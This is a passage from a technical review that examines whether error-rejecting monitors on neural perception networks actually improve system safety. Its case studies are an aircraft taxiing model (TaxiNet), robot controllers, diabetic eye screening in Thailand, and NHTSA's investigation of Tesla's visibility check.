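In the second scoring, an error counted only if the detector missed a car stopped ahead, which happened in about 0.5% of the images. The monitor's safety gain was zero. The paper's abstract nevertheless says the monitor gave a better increase in safety than its competitors, and the discussion attributes the low gain to the limited room for improvement inside the ODD. The test set is too small to show whether the monitor is useless against dangerous errors, because 0.5% of it is only about eleven images. A monitor that rejected 3.2% of images at random would also accept all eleven about 70% of the time.

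## Closed-loop studies of whether better accuracy makes a system safer

In a moving vehicle, the network's outputs affect where the vehicle goes and therefore what the camera records next. Engineers call this a closed loop. One wrong output may do no harm because the next one corrects it, but several in a row can steer an aircraft off the pavement. To test whether a check makes a system safer, researchers therefore have to model or simulate the whole loop. *Closing the Loop* (2025) similarly argues that, for networks that predict how other road users will move, driving performance ultimately depends on how prediction and planning interact.

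### A model of a taxiing aircraft

Păsăreanu and colleagues studied an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and the angle between its heading and the line in degrees. A controller uses the two estimates to steer.

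Nobody can write down a formula for every image the camera might record, so the team replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They divided positions into five groups (centre, slightly left, far left, slightly right and far right) and headings into three (straight, left and right). Then they ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it gave each estimate for each true group, which produced a table called a confusion matrix. The aircraft was heading straight in 7,035 images, and TaxiNet estimated "left" for 2,139 of them, so in the model an aircraft heading straight appears to be heading left with a probability of 2,139/7,035, or 30.4%.

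The full model is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. Each move has three steps:

1. The model draws an estimated position and an estimated heading at random, using the probabilities for the aircraft's true state.
2. The controller applies a fixed rule to the estimates and chooses to go straight, turn left or turn right.
3. The aircraft moves to its next position and heading.

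A run fails if the aircraft leaves the taxiway (more than 8 metres from the centre line) or turns more than 35 degrees away from the centre line. A program called PRISM calculates the probability of each failure within a given number of moves.

The team built the check by using Prophecy to mine rules from TaxiNet's neuron values on a separate set of 5,554 images. They kept rules that predict an error of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees and that applied to many images. One rule applied to 755 images, and TaxiNet was wrong on all of them. An image fails the check if it satisfies any of the chosen rules. When an image fails, the system reads the camera again, and it aborts if ten readings in a row fail.

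### Which errors the check removed

Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the check. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 70.0% of all images (7,775) and 76.0% of those that passed (6,935). By subtraction, it was correct for 840 of the 1,983 images that failed, or 42.4%. The check therefore withheld 1,143 wrong headings. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have withheld about 595, so the check helps predict errors.

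The benefit was very uneven, as the breakdown by true heading shows.

| True heading | Images | Pass rate | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, passes | Accuracy, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 94.8% | 95.7% | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 78.7% | 67.5% | 72.7% | 48.3% |
| Right | 1,972 | 80.9% | 51.6% | 63.2% | 2.4% |
| All | 11,108 | 82.1% | 70.0% | 76.0% | 42.4% |

TaxiNet was wrong on 367 of the 376 images the check rejected when the aircraft was heading right, but on only 2 of the 110 it rejected when the aircraft was heading left.

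The position estimates are harder to use because the published counts for passing images add up to 9,094 instead of 9,125. Most of the rows are consistent, though, and in one of these, for aircraft slightly right of the centre line, accuracy fell from 65.8% to 62.8%. The check rejected 407 of those images, and TaxiNet had estimated the position correctly in 353 of the rejected images.

One possible reason for such losses is that the rules and the tables define errors differently. The rules count an estimate that is 6 degrees off as an error, but it can still fall in the correct heading group. An estimate that is 1 degree off can fall in the wrong group.

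### From fewer errors to fewer failures

The model gave lower probabilities for both kinds of failure with the check. Păsăreanu and colleagues conclude that better accuracy led to better safety. They present the probabilities as graphs, but we can use the published model to calculate them for three moves. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight.

| Failure within three moves | No check | With check |
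|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Turns too far | 1.71% | 0.76% |

The heading error rate fell by only a fifth, from 30% to 24%, but both risks fell by more than half. To leave the taxiway in three moves, the aircraft has to make an unnecessary turn and then carry on in the wrong direction twice, so reductions in the chance of each step multiply. Almost all of the risk is on the right-hand side. The chance of an unnecessary right turn fell from 26.6% to 23.7%. The chance of then carrying on instead of correcting fell from 19.9% to 14.9% on the second move and from 17.2% to 11.1% on the third.

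The check also happened to remove many of the most dangerous errors. If the aircraft is heading right and TaxiNet estimates "left", the controller may steer even further right. The check rejected 135 of the 211 images with this error, or 64%, compared with 34% of all heading errors. Another check could reach the same 76% accuracy by removing other errors but improve safety much less.

In one small example from the model, better accuracy makes the aircraft less safe because two errors can cancel out. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and heading straight, but TaxiNet estimates that it is slightly to the right and heading left. An aircraft in that position would already be returning to the line, so the controller steers straight, which is the correct action. With the check, TaxiNet identified the centre position more often (90.9% of the time instead of 84.2%), so position errors cancelled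 out its heading errors less often, and the heading errors caused more unnecessary right turns.

Combining the improved heading estimates with the original position estimates gives a 0.36% chance of leaving the taxiway in three moves, slightly lower than the 0.40% when both sets of estimates come from the check. The lower accuracy slightly right of the line also contributes to this difference. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because the position counts are inconsistent, and it could change over longer runs.

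### Errors that last

The model samples new errors at every step, so an aircraft that has just misestimated its position may estimate it correctly at the next step. Real errors can last longer. A shadow across the taxiway that misleads the network in one frame will probably mislead it in the next.

Suppose that an aircraft that continues in the wrong direction on one move always does so again on the next. Its chance of leaving the taxiway in three moves rises from 0.91% to 5.6% without the check, and from 0.40% to 3.7% with it. The check now removes only a third of the risk. An aircraft with the check and persistent errors is about four times as likely to leave the taxiway as one with no check and independent errors, even though its network is more accurate.

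The model relies on the same assumption for repeated readings. Each reading fails with probability 17.9%, whatever happened before, so the chance that ten in a row fail is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. Păsăreanu and colleagues take the low probability of aborting as a sign that the fail-safe works well. But they suggest that a run of failures could indicate a serious sensor fault or bad weather, in which case the readings would not be independent.

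To see how much this matters, let q be the share of readings that fail and ρ the correlation between one reading and the next. The chance that the first ten readings all fail is then

q × [q + ρ(1 − q)]⁹.

| Correlation between readings | Chance that another failure follows a failure | Chance that the first ten all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9% | 3 in 100 million |
| 0.5 | 59% | 1 in 650 |
| 0.9 | 92% | 1 in 12 |
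| 1 | 100% | 1 in 6 |

The study doesn't measure this correlation, but it could plausibly be high for frames taken a fraction of a second apart. The abort would then be routine, so its safety would matter a great deal.

Outputs after the camera is read again may also be less accurate than in the model. In the model, every accepted image has the accuracy of an average passing image, even if several readings of the same scene have just failed. If TaxiNet is still right only 42.4% of the time when an image of such a scene finally passes, overall accuracy is 0.821 × 76.0% + 0.179 × 42.4% = 70.0%, the same as without the check.

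The model also uses the same pass rate for every state. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a separate rate for each state would be more precise, and the rates in the heading table vary from 79% to 95%. This simplification matters less than the assumption that failures are independent, because even at the lowest rate, the chance of ten independent failures in a row is only about 2 in 10 million.

### Bright and dark taxiways

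The taxiing model also assumes that the mix of images stays the same over time. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* by dividing the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

They built a separate confusion matrix for each lighting condition and modelled 20 moves in one condition followed by 20 more in the same or a different condition. They also modelled a pooled condition, in which the lighting is drawn at random for each move. None of these models includes a check. The table gives the highest probability of failure for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centre line and heading straight.

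| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled model overstates the risk tenfold in constant bright light and greatly understates it in constant darkness. An operator could use the separate results to allow taxiing only in good light, which would probably improve safety more than the mined rules would.

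The order of conditions can matter because the first 20 moves determine the position and heading from which the aircraft starts the next 20. If the order is unknown, Watson and colleagues use a rule that bounds the risk for any sequence. If they can show that the aircraft fails with probability at most ε in any one condition and, when it survives, ends in a state where the same bound applies, then the risk of failure over k conditions is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 5% and ten conditions, this limit is about 40%.

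The mined rules must have distinguished some right headings from wrong ones in the same light, rather than only recognising dark images. The accuracies in the lighting results imply that about 57% of the images were dark. Even if all 1,983 rejected images had been dark, choosing them at random from the dark images would have yielded about 915 heading errors, whereas the check rejected 1,143.

In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu simulated a centre-line tracking system at different times of day and found a similar dependence on light. The success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Images taken earlier were darker than the training images, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's shadow was clearly visible. These lighting conditions last for hours, so taking another picture won't help.

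### Choosing what to do after a failed check

In the taxiing study, a failed check always leads to another reading. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an algorithm to select the response. Its method, DeepDECS, can use several checks at once, such as a confidence threshold and a test of stability under small input changes.

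Two checks give four combinations of results. DeepDECS measures the network's errors separately for each combination on labelled test data, adds them to a Markov model of the system, and searches for controllers that meet stated requirements. In one example, a mobile robot must decide at each waypoint whether to go on or wait to avoid a collision with another robot. The controller must complete the journey without a collision at least 90% of the time. Among controllers that do, DeepDECS looks for the best trade-offs between avoiding collisions and saving time.

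This relaxes the assumption that a system should use every output that passes and discard every output that fails. The controller can move on after a prediction that passed both checks and wait after one that passed neither. The search also optimizes directly for fewer collisions and shorter journeys instead of higher accuracy. The results still depend on the test data being representative of the conditions of use.

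Fan and Lin (2025), in *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, trained a collision predictor on unrepresentative data from a small region of possible situations, then ran a simulated robot in a much wider range. They compared the predictor with random guessing, using the same controller.

| | Accuracy | Moves without a collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 68.6% | 78.6% | 11.8 |
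| Random guessing | 50.1% | 81.2% | 14.3 |

The network was right more often than random guessing but led to more collisions. Guessing was also safer in a second test, in which the situations drifted gradually (84.1% safe, compared with 82.5% for the network).

A worked example in the paper suggests why. After the conditions changed, the network recognised 83% of the safe situations but missed 92% of the collisions. If a quarter of situations lead to a collision, as Fan and Lin assume, this network is right 64% of the time. Random guessing misses only half of the collisions, and although it makes the robot wait more often when the way is clear, this slows the robot without making it less safe.

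This is a direct counterexample to the idea that a more accurate network always makes a system safer, though it doesn't show that accuracy is generally useless. When Fan and Lin retrained the network during operation and adjusted the controller to match, accuracy rose to 85.9% and the share of collision-free moves rose to 90.5%. Their method relaxes the assumption that conditions stay the same, but it requires identifying afterwards which predictions were wrong.

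### Predicting failures of the whole system

Another approach is to monitor whether the assumptions behind a safety proof still hold. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) first prove that a system is safe under explicit assumptions. For each assumption, they then build a monitor that estimates the probability that it holds. They combine these estimates, most simply by multiplying them, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72.

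One test used a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. One monitor estimated whether the vehicle's position and heading were within the range that the proof covers. The other tested whether its recent movements matched the model used in the proof. In about a third of the runs, a fin got stuck and limited how sharply the vehicle could turn. The product of the two monitors' confidences predicted whether the vehicle would stay within the limits for the next 30 seconds with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.80 and 0.66 for the separate monitors. In a simpler test with a car climbing a hill, the product reached 0.78 and the separate monitors 0.70 and 0.67.

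Ruchkin and colleagues also found that the underwater vehicle stayed safe in 6% of the cases where an assumption was violated, and the car succeeded in 18%. These figures, which an ordinary accuracy test can't provide, are useful for designing a fallback because they give the share of alarms that would be unnecessary even if the monitor never made a mistake.

The framework relaxes the assumption that the conditions behind a safety analysis always hold in operation, but it makes others, including that violations of the different conditions are independent once the combined confidence is known. The networks in these experiments were controllers that took a few measurements as input, so the results don't show that the approach would work with camera images. When the team tuned the car's monitors to be more conservative, one of them became less conservative in its most confident predictions.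 The team suggests using such monitors for early warning, not for the final decision about safety.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) presents SelfOracle, a tool that predicts crashes more directly. It uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error over a series of images to warn that a self-driving car is about to crash or leave the road. The researchers tested it in a driving simulator with changing daylight, rain and snow, and produced a dataset of 765 labelled episodes in which a car crashed or went out of bounds. Its false-alarm rate was 1% in normal conditions. The area under its precision-recall curve, which summarises how well it finds failures without raising false alarms, was twice that of DeepRoad's earlier input validation method.

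The simulator runs the whole loop, so the study doesn't have to assume that errors are independent or equally harmful. A series of small errors counts as a failure if it ends in a crash, but an error that the car recovers from doesn't. Even a correct warning can come too late to prevent a crash.

### Allowing for uncertain estimates

The probabilities in the taxiing model are estimates. Among images that passed the check, TaxiNet classified a right heading as left in 76 of 1,596 cases (4.8%). If the images were independent, the 95% confidence interval for this rate would be about 3.7% to 5.8%. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the risk of failure, but the calculation could not finish within two hours for more than three moves. Even for three moves, they had to leave out errors that never occurred in the test images. For example, TaxiNet never classified a left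 heading as right in 1,991 passing images, but a true rate of up to 0.15% would be consistent with that.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace each exact probability with an interval and calculate the worst case. They also allow for differences between situations that a model groups into one state. Suppose a model treats all distances from 10 to 20 metres as one state, and a car's network detects an obstacle 99% of the time at 10 metres but only 80% of the time at 20. An average of 90% would overstate the detection rate at 20 metres. Cleaveland and colleagues use logistic regression to estimate how the detection rate changes with distance and widen the interval accordingly.

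They prove that the resulting model is pessimistic enough with high probability, and test it on automatic emergency braking with a recent YOLO detector in a driving simulator. The model did not overestimate safety in these tests, while simpler models did. The method does not require the measured probabilities to be exact, but its intervals still depend on labelled data from the conditions in which the car will drive.

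Perception can also be analysed without probabilities. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) separates the camera and network from the controller and the vehicle's movement. Engineers can then analyse the conventional parts with established methods and work out what perception would have to get right for the rest of the system to be safe. Watson and colleagues point out that these requirements guarantee safety if the network meets them, but don't measure the risk if it doesn't.

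### Acting on several possible states

A network can also output a set of possible states instead of a single one. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* for a simulated robot on a taxiway, with the same five positions and three headings as the TaxiNet model. They used labelled images to choose how large the sets must be to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A component called a shield then permits an action only if it is safe enough in every state in the set.

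For example, if the set contains "far right, heading straight" and "far right, heading right", turning left may be acceptable in both cases. If it contains "far left, heading left" and "far right, heading right", turning left, turning right and going straight are each dangerous in at least one case, so the shield permits no action and the robot is stuck.

Scarbro and colleagues compared this design with a shield that trusts a single estimate. Using sets generally made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. At the 95% setting, the robot rarely got stuck and was more likely to complete its run than with the simpler shield. At higher settings, such as 99%, the sets became larger, and the robot failed less often partly because it got stuck first. It was then less likely to complete its run than with the simpler shield.

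This relaxes the assumption that the controller must act on a single estimate. But the 95% guarantee applies only if the images in operation come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, and the shield affects where the robot goes and which images it captures. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images with the shield in place and repeating the process, but leave this for future work.

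They do prove a limit on the overall risk for a robot that has perfect perception and never gets stuck. If every permitted action has a risk of at most λ, the risk over n moves is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. Even this limit can be too weak to be useful. With λ = 0.1, the strictest setting in their tests, it is 96% over 30 moves.

### Designing the fallback

Both taxiway models treat a stopped run as a separate outcome and do not include what happens next. Scarbro and colleagues list possible responses, such as taking another reading, going straight, halting or calling an operator, but do not study which to choose. Each response could itself cause harm. Going straight is dangerous for an aircraft heading for the edge, and halting could be dangerous on a runway that another aircraft is about to use.

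A rough calculation shows how often the fallback could cause failures before it cancelled the benefit of a check. In the three-move calculation, the check lowered the combined risk of leaving the taxiway and turning too far from 2.6% to 1.2%, preventing about 1.5 failures in every 100 runs. If the aircraft aborted in 8 of every 100 runs, as it might with highly correlated readings, the check would make it safer only if fewer than about one in five aborts caused a comparable failure. Stopping on an empty taxiway should easily stay below that limit. If the aircraft aborted in half of all runs, the limit would be about one in 35.

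He and colleagues describe several fallbacks for their aircraft, including dead reckoning, stopping, and contacting a remote operator. Dead reckoning estimates the current position from the last known position, speed and heading. It needs no camera, but its errors grow with time. At 5 metres per second, for example, an undetected heading error of 2 degrees moves the aircraft sideways by about 17 centimetres each second. An aircraft that starts on the centre line would reach the 8-metre limit after about 46 seconds. Dead reckoning could therefore cover a short gap in usable images, but not fog that lasts for hours.

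They also avoid triggering the fallback for problems the system can tolerate. Their monitor ignores heading estimates outside the normal range if they last less than two seconds, because the controller can correct for short disturbances. For dirt on the lens, they simulated dark spots in different parts of the image and mapped where a spot made the aircraft likely to leave its path. Spots near the horizon or the front wheel were dangerous, while spots in many other places did no harm. At run time, the monitor locates the dirt, compares its position with the map and raises an alarm only if a dangerous obstruction persists.

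## Deployed systems that reject poor inputs

In clinics and cars, a person often takes over after a failed check. Field evidence from an eye-screening system in Thailand and Tesla's driver-assistance software in the United States shows that the outcome depends heavily on what that person can do next.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina's blood vessels and eventually cause blindness, so clinics regularly photograph diabetic patients' eyes. Nurses at the Thai clinics used to email normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and the results usually took another week or two. Google built a deep-learning system that could assess a photograph on the spot.

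In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the system. The fieldwork took place in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, in partnership with Thailand's health ministry (Google, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

The developers trained the network on high-quality scans and designed the system to reject photographs below a quality threshold. It rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's account of the work by Beede and colleagues. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

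A patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing a rejected photograph. The system had to upload each image for processing, so a retake probably meant another wait in clinics with slow internet. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

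Nurses were especially frustrated when the system rejected a photograph that they believed showed no disease. Their opinion is some evidence, since most said they were comfortable judging whether disease was present, although they found its severity harder to judge. But their skill varied, and their belief doesn't show that the network would have been right about those photographs.

A photograph that is too dark for the network may also be too dark for a specialist, so the high rejection rate doesn't prove that the threshold was too strict. Lowering the threshold would give more patients an immediate result, but the accuracy of those additional results is unknown. Better lighting could raise the pass rate without accepting worse images. Beede and colleagues recommended changes to both the clinic environment and the system.

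### Counting patients who get no result

A larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, analysed 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The system's accuracy was 94.7% for retinopathy severe enough to threaten sight. In total, 2,412 patients (31.5%) were referred for retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, ungradable images or poor eyesight. Because that total combines medical reasons with image quality, it does not show how much extra work the quality check created.

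A screening system's apparent accuracy can depend on how a study counts ungradable patients. Suppose 80 of 1,000 patients have the disease. The quality check rejects 200 as ungradable, including 20 with the disease. Among the 800 who pass, the network detects 54 of the 60 with the disease and clears 703 of the 740 without it. The table gives the results under three counting rules.

| How the study counts rejected patients | Diseased patients counted as correct | Healthy patients counted as correct | Overall accuracy |
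|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 90.0% | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| Counts them as referrals | 92.5% | 76.4% | 77.7% |
| Counts them as failures | 67.5% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Excluding rejected patients measures how reliable a result is for patients who receive one. A health service planning its specialist appointments would learn more from counting rejected patients as referrals. In the example, it would have to see 291 patients, 200 of them only because their photographs were rejected.

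Counting rejections as referrals also assumes that patients attend. If only half of the diseased patients with rejected photographs attended their referral, and everyone with a positive result did, the programme would find 64 of the 80 diseased patients, or 80%. A study that left out the rejected patients would report 90%. The check would have prevented some wrong results, but the programme would still have missed the ten diseased patients who did not attend after their photographs were rejected.

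As an additional safeguard in the Thai study, regional retina specialists reviewed every image. This is a much stronger fallback than sending a patient away, but it uses the specialists' time that automated screening is meant to save. A commentary on the study, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, lists potential advantages of AI that include more objective decisions about which images are ungradable, more efficient use of resources and better attendance at referrals. It says the study left important questions about these advantages unanswered.

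### Tesla's visibility check

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. It perceives the road only through cameras. In mid-2021, when Tesla began phasing out radar, it added a system meant to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver.

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, began investigating this software in October 2024 after reports of four crashes in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall but does not mean NHTSA has found a defect. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) estimates that the investigation covers 3,203,754 vehicles. It counts nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and lists six more recent incidents for analysis.

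The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles in its earlier stage and later expanded to cover more, including newer model years. The later total is the number of vehicles under investigation, not the number with a faulty check.

NHTSA reports that, in the crashes it reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or did not warn the driver until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, with missing or late warnings. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This is good evidence that the check can fail when a driver needs it.

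NHTSA has not established how often the check fails or whether its failures amount to a safety defect. The March document says the incidents "raise concerns" about both the original check and its updated version. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) still referred to an "alleged defect". It also said drivers in the nine crashes "may have been unaware" that conditions had exceeded the software's abilities or that they needed to intervene.

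### Tesla's response

Tesla started work on an update to the check on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla found in its analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed.

Even if the update had prevented all three crashes, six would remain. An earlier warning might also have come too late, or the driver might have missed it. The estimate may also be optimistic, because NHTSA's closing document for the earlier stage refers to updates made in response to known crashes. Testing a fix on the crashes that prompted it is a bit like testing a network on its training images. New crashes would be a better test, which is one reason the six recent incidents matter.

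Tesla also said in April 2025 that it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If this works, it would improve the camera images, and Tesla would have to retune the check, because one tuned to the old images might warn about glare that the software could now handle. NHTSA has asked whether Tesla adjusted the check's thresholds because of photon counting. The crashes under investigation also involve fog and airborne dust, so fixing glare would address only part of the problem.

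The public can check little of Tesla's case. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire response, leaving no public version. In March 2026, Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold marked information about eight reported incidents (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026).

The July letter contains 24 requests, with answers originally due on 12 August. On 6 August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of them, including those on individual crashes, software changes and driver alerts. The answer to the request for the check's error counts was still due on 12 August.

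### Warnings that a driver can use

The effect of the Tesla check depends on how quickly a driver notices the warning and reacts. At 100 km/h, a driver who needs two seconds to look up and start braking travels about 56 metres before the car begins to slow down. A warning one second before impact may therefore be useless to the driver, even if a software test counts it as a successful detection.

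According to NHTSA's letter, a 2024 update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why Tesla made the change and whether it tested the effect on drivers' ability to recognise and respond to the alert. The change could make the system less safe even if the check's decisions stayed the same. A quieter alert might make sense if frequent false alarms had taught drivers to ignore the old one, but showing this would require evidence from drivers.

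False alarms have a more direct consequence when they cause braking. NHTSA asks Tesla to describe every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary slowdowns they cause. It also asks how each change affected missed detections, since reducing false alarms by only moving the threshold risks missing more cases of poor visibility.

In the letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla or its chief executive, Elon Musk, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each is accurate. A driver who believes the whiteout claim may take the lack of a warning as a sign that the software can detect the road. NHTSA separately asks whether consumers' understanding of what the system can do in poor visibility is correct.

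### What regulators ask a check to show

In its letter, NHTSA asks for much of the evidence needed to evaluate the original check and the newer "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it requests the counts of true and false positives and negatives, the thresholds, and the number of training, validation and test examples that show conditions such as fog, glare and dust. It also asks how long the software takes to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver, and which conditions the software cannot recognise.

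But the letter doesn't specify what should count as a true positive. The label could be "fog is present" or "the software missed the vehicle ahead". If FSD detects the vehicle ahead in 95 of 100 foggy scenes, a check that warns in all 100 has perfect recall under the first definition, but 95 of its warnings are false under the second. Tesla could report low error counts under the first definition without showing that the check predicts perception errors.

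The letter's definition of reduced visibility adds to the ambiguity. It covers only conditions that the vehicle cannot clear and that prevent the software from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Rain that the wipers remove might not count. Whether visibility is "reduced" also depends partly on the software, so the same fog could count for one version but not another.

NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. These distances could show which conditions are dangerous, but not which individual outputs are wrong. NHTSA also asks for video, the software's planned path and the time between the last visibility alert and the impact for each crash. Those records could link a failed or passed check to a particular error, but only for drives that ended in a crash.

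NHTSA also requests material related to a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of camera-only perception. A second sensor could, for example, detect a vehicle that the camera software has missed, which a check on the camera image can't do.

In its aviation guidance, EASA asks developers to monitor both the range and the distribution of inputs, which require different tests. Suppose an air taxi's network is allowed to operate at heights between 20 and 50 metres, and its training images are spread evenly over that range. If the aircraft then makes ten flights, all above 45 metres, every image passes a range check. But if flight heights followed the training distribution independently, the chance of ten such flights would be about one in 60 million. A monitor can detect this change only by combining evidence over time, and that wouldn't show whether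 the network is less accurate near 50 metres.

Neither test by itself shows that the check predicts errors. For example, the position rule that Dario and colleagues tested on runway images enforced its limits correctly but caught barely more errors than random rejection. An applicant might reasonably use such a rule because it keeps the aircraft in the conditions that engineers have tested. The applicant would need labelled outputs from both sides of the limit to claim that the rule also recognises errors.

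### The missing answers

Once a system rejects an input, its operators have little reason to find out whether the network would have been right. Suppose a screening system accepts 80% of photographs and its network is right on 95% of those. The network's accuracy on the other 20% is unknown, so its accuracy on all photographs could be from 76% to 96%. The check might therefore have raised accuracy by up to 19 percentage points, or lowered it by up to one.

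The clinic could answer most of this question with a fairly small sample of rejected photographs. It could run the network on them without showing anyone the results, then compare those results with a full eye examination. If the network were right on 70 of 100 randomly chosen rejected photographs, the estimated benefit of the check would be 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 7.

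Using only the patients who attend a specialist appointment would be less reliable. If the system rejected 200 patients, 100 of them attended, and the network was right on 70 of those, its accuracy on all 200 could be anywhere from 35% to 85%, because its accuracy on the other 100 would be unknown. The benefit could therefore be anywhere from 2 to 12 points. Patients who attend may have better transport, more flexible jobs or more noticeable symptoms than those who do not, and collecting more records of the same kind would not remove this bias.

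A specialist who reviews the same photograph may also have to call it ungradable if it is too blurred to show the disease. Examining the eye itself would be better, and the examination can take place days later because the disease usually changes slowly.

A road scene changes within seconds, but engineers can label recorded video afterwards, and later frames may reveal a car that fog had hidden. This requires good records. Tesla told NHTSA that it could not consistently identify crashes that happened with FSD engaged because of limitations in its data and labelling, and NHTSA thinks crashes may have gone unreported as a result.

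Crash records also leave out errors that didn't lead to a crash. Suppose that poor visibility causes FSD to miss a vehicle ahead on 10,000 occasions, that drivers who receive a timely warning always avoid a crash, and that 1% of those who receive none crash. The table compares two checks.

| Timely warnings | Occasions without one | Crashes | Crashes without a timely warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 1 | 100% |
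| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 100% |

In both cases, every crash follows a missing or late warning, even though one check misses 50 times as many errors as the other. NHTSA's finding about warnings in the crashes it reviewed therefore fits both a check that usually works and one that often fails. The number of crashes would help distinguish them only if we also knew how often cars using FSD met such conditions. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which is useful but doesn't separate miles in fog from miles in clear weather. The records also leave out false alarms that did not lead to a crash.

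Finally, users change the data when they respond to the check. A nurse whose photograph is too dark may give the network a much better input by retaking it in better light, or may get the old photograph past the check by brightening it, which doesn't recover the missing detail. Both photographs would count as passes, so a clinic would have to record how each accepted image was made to know whether its check still works.
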